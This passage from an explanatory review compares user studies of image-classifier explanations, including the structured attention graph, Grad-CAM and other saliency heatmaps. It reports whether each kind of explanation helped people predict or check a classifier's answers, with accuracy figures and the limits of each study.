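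The team later reported that an earlier version of the graph didn't help, although students spent 140% more time on the questions than they did without an explanation. They spent much of that time matching the patches in the two blurred versions to the small pictures in the graph. The team then let students click on a version to highlight the pictures that overlap with it. Response times fell by 30% and accuracy rose from 66% to 86%. Students still took about 70% longer with the improved graph than with a heatmap.

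Shitole and colleagues recruited 40 more students to test the graph and the highlighting separately. One group used the graph without highlighting. The other had the highlighting but saw only the graph's top row of sufficient regions, not the smaller parts below. Both groups scored significantly lower than the students who had the complete display. Removing the highlighting also made students slower, while removing the lower rows made them faster.

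The highlighting therefore made the graph easier to search, and the lower rows showed how far the confidence falls when a patch disappears, which the top row does not show. A list of alternative regions alone did not give the full benefit, but it may still have been better than a heatmap, since every score of 8 or more came from a student using the graph or one of its two reduced versions.

In both reduced versions, students were still more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so that benefit doesn't seem to depend on the highlighting or the lower rows.

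### How far the result goes

The comparison favoured the graph. The questions asked students to compare the network's confidence on partly hidden versions of the photograph. The graph shows the network's confidence on other partly hidden versions, while the heatmaps show no confidences. In the five-patch example, a student could answer by finding {D,E} in the graph and noticing that one version in the question contains it. That takes some reasoning, but the student doesn't need to know what D and E show or why the network responds to them.

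The students with heatmaps had no highlighting tool either. If the 66% is for the same graph without highlighting, that graph beat the heatmaps by about 12 points, compared with more than 30 for the complete display. A fairer comparison would have given the heatmap students a tool that totals the heat visible in each version.

The later account says the task used pictures with several sufficient regions, but the original paper describes a random sample from ten ImageNet classes. If the later account is right, the test used the pictures on which a single heatmap leaves out the most. The beam search usually found only one separate region per picture, so the gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary sample.

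Every student answered first without an explanation and then with one. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, criticise an earlier study for using this order, because people can improve through practice alone. Practice might explain part of the rise from 57% to 86%, but it can't easily explain the difference between the groups, since the students with heatmaps also answered twice and did not improve.

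The best-supported result is that these students could not use a single heatmap to compare partly blurred pictures, at least for VGG-Net and for pictures with several sufficient regions. The graph helped them do this when it came with the highlighting. Each graph describes only one picture, so this result doesn't show whether the graph would help them predict the network's output on a new photograph.

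### When Grad-CAM helps

In a much larger study with 1,150 participants, Colin and colleagues found that Grad-CAM can help people predict a classifier's answers on new pictures. Participants first studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted its answers on seven new pictures without heatmaps, and repeated both steps twice with other pictures. Each person saw at most one kind of explanation. One group saw no heatmaps, and another saw heatmaps that didn't depend on the classifier, to control for the possibility that any heatmap makes people pay more attention.

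The study used three classification tasks. In the first, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network separated two families of leaves that can't be told apart by shape alone. The third used ResNet50 and two kinds of fox that it often confuses. In the husky-wolf and fox tasks, half the network answers people saw were wrong, so recognising the animal was not enough to predict the network's answer. The table gives the average accuracy of people's predictions over the three rounds.

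| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM was the best of six methods on huskies and wolves, with a gain of about 21 points. On leaves, its gain of 7 points was not statistically significant. Integrated gradients had a slightly larger gain on leaves, which was significant. No method helped with the foxes.

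Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show which areas of an image matter to the network but not which features in those areas it responds to. Heat on the snow is almost enough to reveal the rule for wolves, but heat on a fox's ears doesn't show whether the network responds to their length, shape or colour. They found that heatmaps helped less when the marked areas of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation. The evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from three tasks.

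Heatmaps also don't show which patches work together. This matters little for the husky classifier, because a single cue explains most of its answers.

In Colin and colleagues' study of six heatmap methods, those with better (lower) deletion scores were no more useful to people and, if anything, were slightly less useful. I-GOS was not one of the six, but given this result, its low deletion scores are a poor reason to expect that it will help people predict a network better.

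### Smaller gains on ordinary classifiers

The husky classifier had a deliberate flaw that was easy to describe. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) used a more ordinary classifier, a VGG16 retrained to find 20 kinds of object in photographs. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds whether it would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 new pictures. For each, participants could study 12 similar pictures with the network's results. Half of them also saw heatmaps for these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer.

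Accuracy was 60.7% with heatmaps and 55.1% without (p = 0.045), a gain of less than one right answer in 14. Both groups did worse than someone who always answered "yes", who would have scored 71% because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 pictures. Participants didn't know this proportion, but their lower scores show how little they had learned about when the network succeeds. Showing them the network's class scores made no significant difference.

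The heatmaps had a larger effect on what people believed the network used. With heatmaps, 84% of the features people named were things a heatmap could mark, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% without. People who saw heatmaps paid less attention to general properties such as colour and background. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that heatmaps could distract people from properties that matter but have no single location.

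A gain of about 6 points would have been hard to detect in the blurred-picture test, which had ten questions and about 20 students per heatmap. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022) raises a similar concern about user studies in general, that multiple-choice answers allow lucky guesses and hide a person's second choice. For this reason, participants in its own study rated how likely they thought each label was. The blurred-picture result is therefore compatible with a small benefit from heatmaps, but not with one close to the graph's.

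In a more recent comparison, Grad-CAM did better than two other methods. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, analysed results from 166 graduates in information and communication technology. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with heatmaps. They then estimated ResNet50's accuracy on the class and judged which of six other photographs it would classify correctly.

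| Heatmap | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong judgements about single pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18 points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21 points | 40% |

People did significantly better with Grad-CAM than with LIME on both tasks, and better than with guided backpropagation at estimating accuracy. But nobody worked without a heatmap, so we can't tell from this study whether Grad-CAM was better than no heatmap. The display may also have favored Grad-CAM. Its heatmap was laid over a clear photograph, whereas the photograph was faint under LIME and absent under guided backpropagation, although the original was always visible above. Kares and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people using Grad-CAM predicted a classifier better than chance.

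People in the three groups gave similar ratings for trust and satisfaction, even though their predictions differed. The I-GOS team reports a stronger mismatch in its own studies, where simple heatmaps often increased people's trust but left their predictions no better or made them worse.

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) proposes that people interpret a heatmap by comparing it with the areas they would have marked themselves for each possible answer. This could explain why heatmaps can mislead. If so, a heatmap that highlights a goldfinch's head would confirm what most people already expect and give them no reason to suspect that the tail is also sufficient.

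Other formats can state a rule directly. *AtomEx* (2026) describes a yes-or-no classifier with a scorecard. Coloured groups mark parts of the picture, and each earns its points if it covers a large enough share of the image. For "prairie chicken", blue, green and purple are worth 4 points each, orange 3 and red 1, and the classifier needs 4 points to answer "yes". Blue, green or purple is enough alone, and so are orange and red together. In the user study, 30 volunteers used the scorecard and six solved examples to predict such classifiers' answers on new photographs, without knowing the category. Unlike the structured attention graph, a scorecard applies to every picture, so the study tests whether people can apply a rule to pictures they haven't seen.

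### Checking a classifier's answers

People often use heatmaps to decide whether to accept an answer they have already seen. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) tested this with radiologists looking for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The radiologists saw each X-ray with a transformer's prediction, gave their own answer, and then saw a heatmap. After seeing the heatmap, they found 65% of the collapsed lungs, up from 64%, and still correctly judged 84% of the X-rays without a collapsed lung.

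Grad-CAM improved neither figure. TMME, a method based on the transformer's attention, raised the share of true cases found from 61% to 64%, only three more answers out of 135. Radiologists rated the two methods about equally useful when the transformer correctly found a collapsed lung. When the transformer was wrong, they rated TMME useful 45% of the time and Grad-CAM 30%. These results concern a transformer, so they are weak evidence about Grad-CAM on the convolutional networks it was designed for.

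*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for image classifiers and also found mixed results. Some studies found that heatmaps improved people's performance, but more found no effect, and it was not uncommon for performance to get worse. Results varied with the task, the pictures and the people. A recurring problem was that heatmaps led people to accept the classifier's answer even when it was wrong or uncertain.
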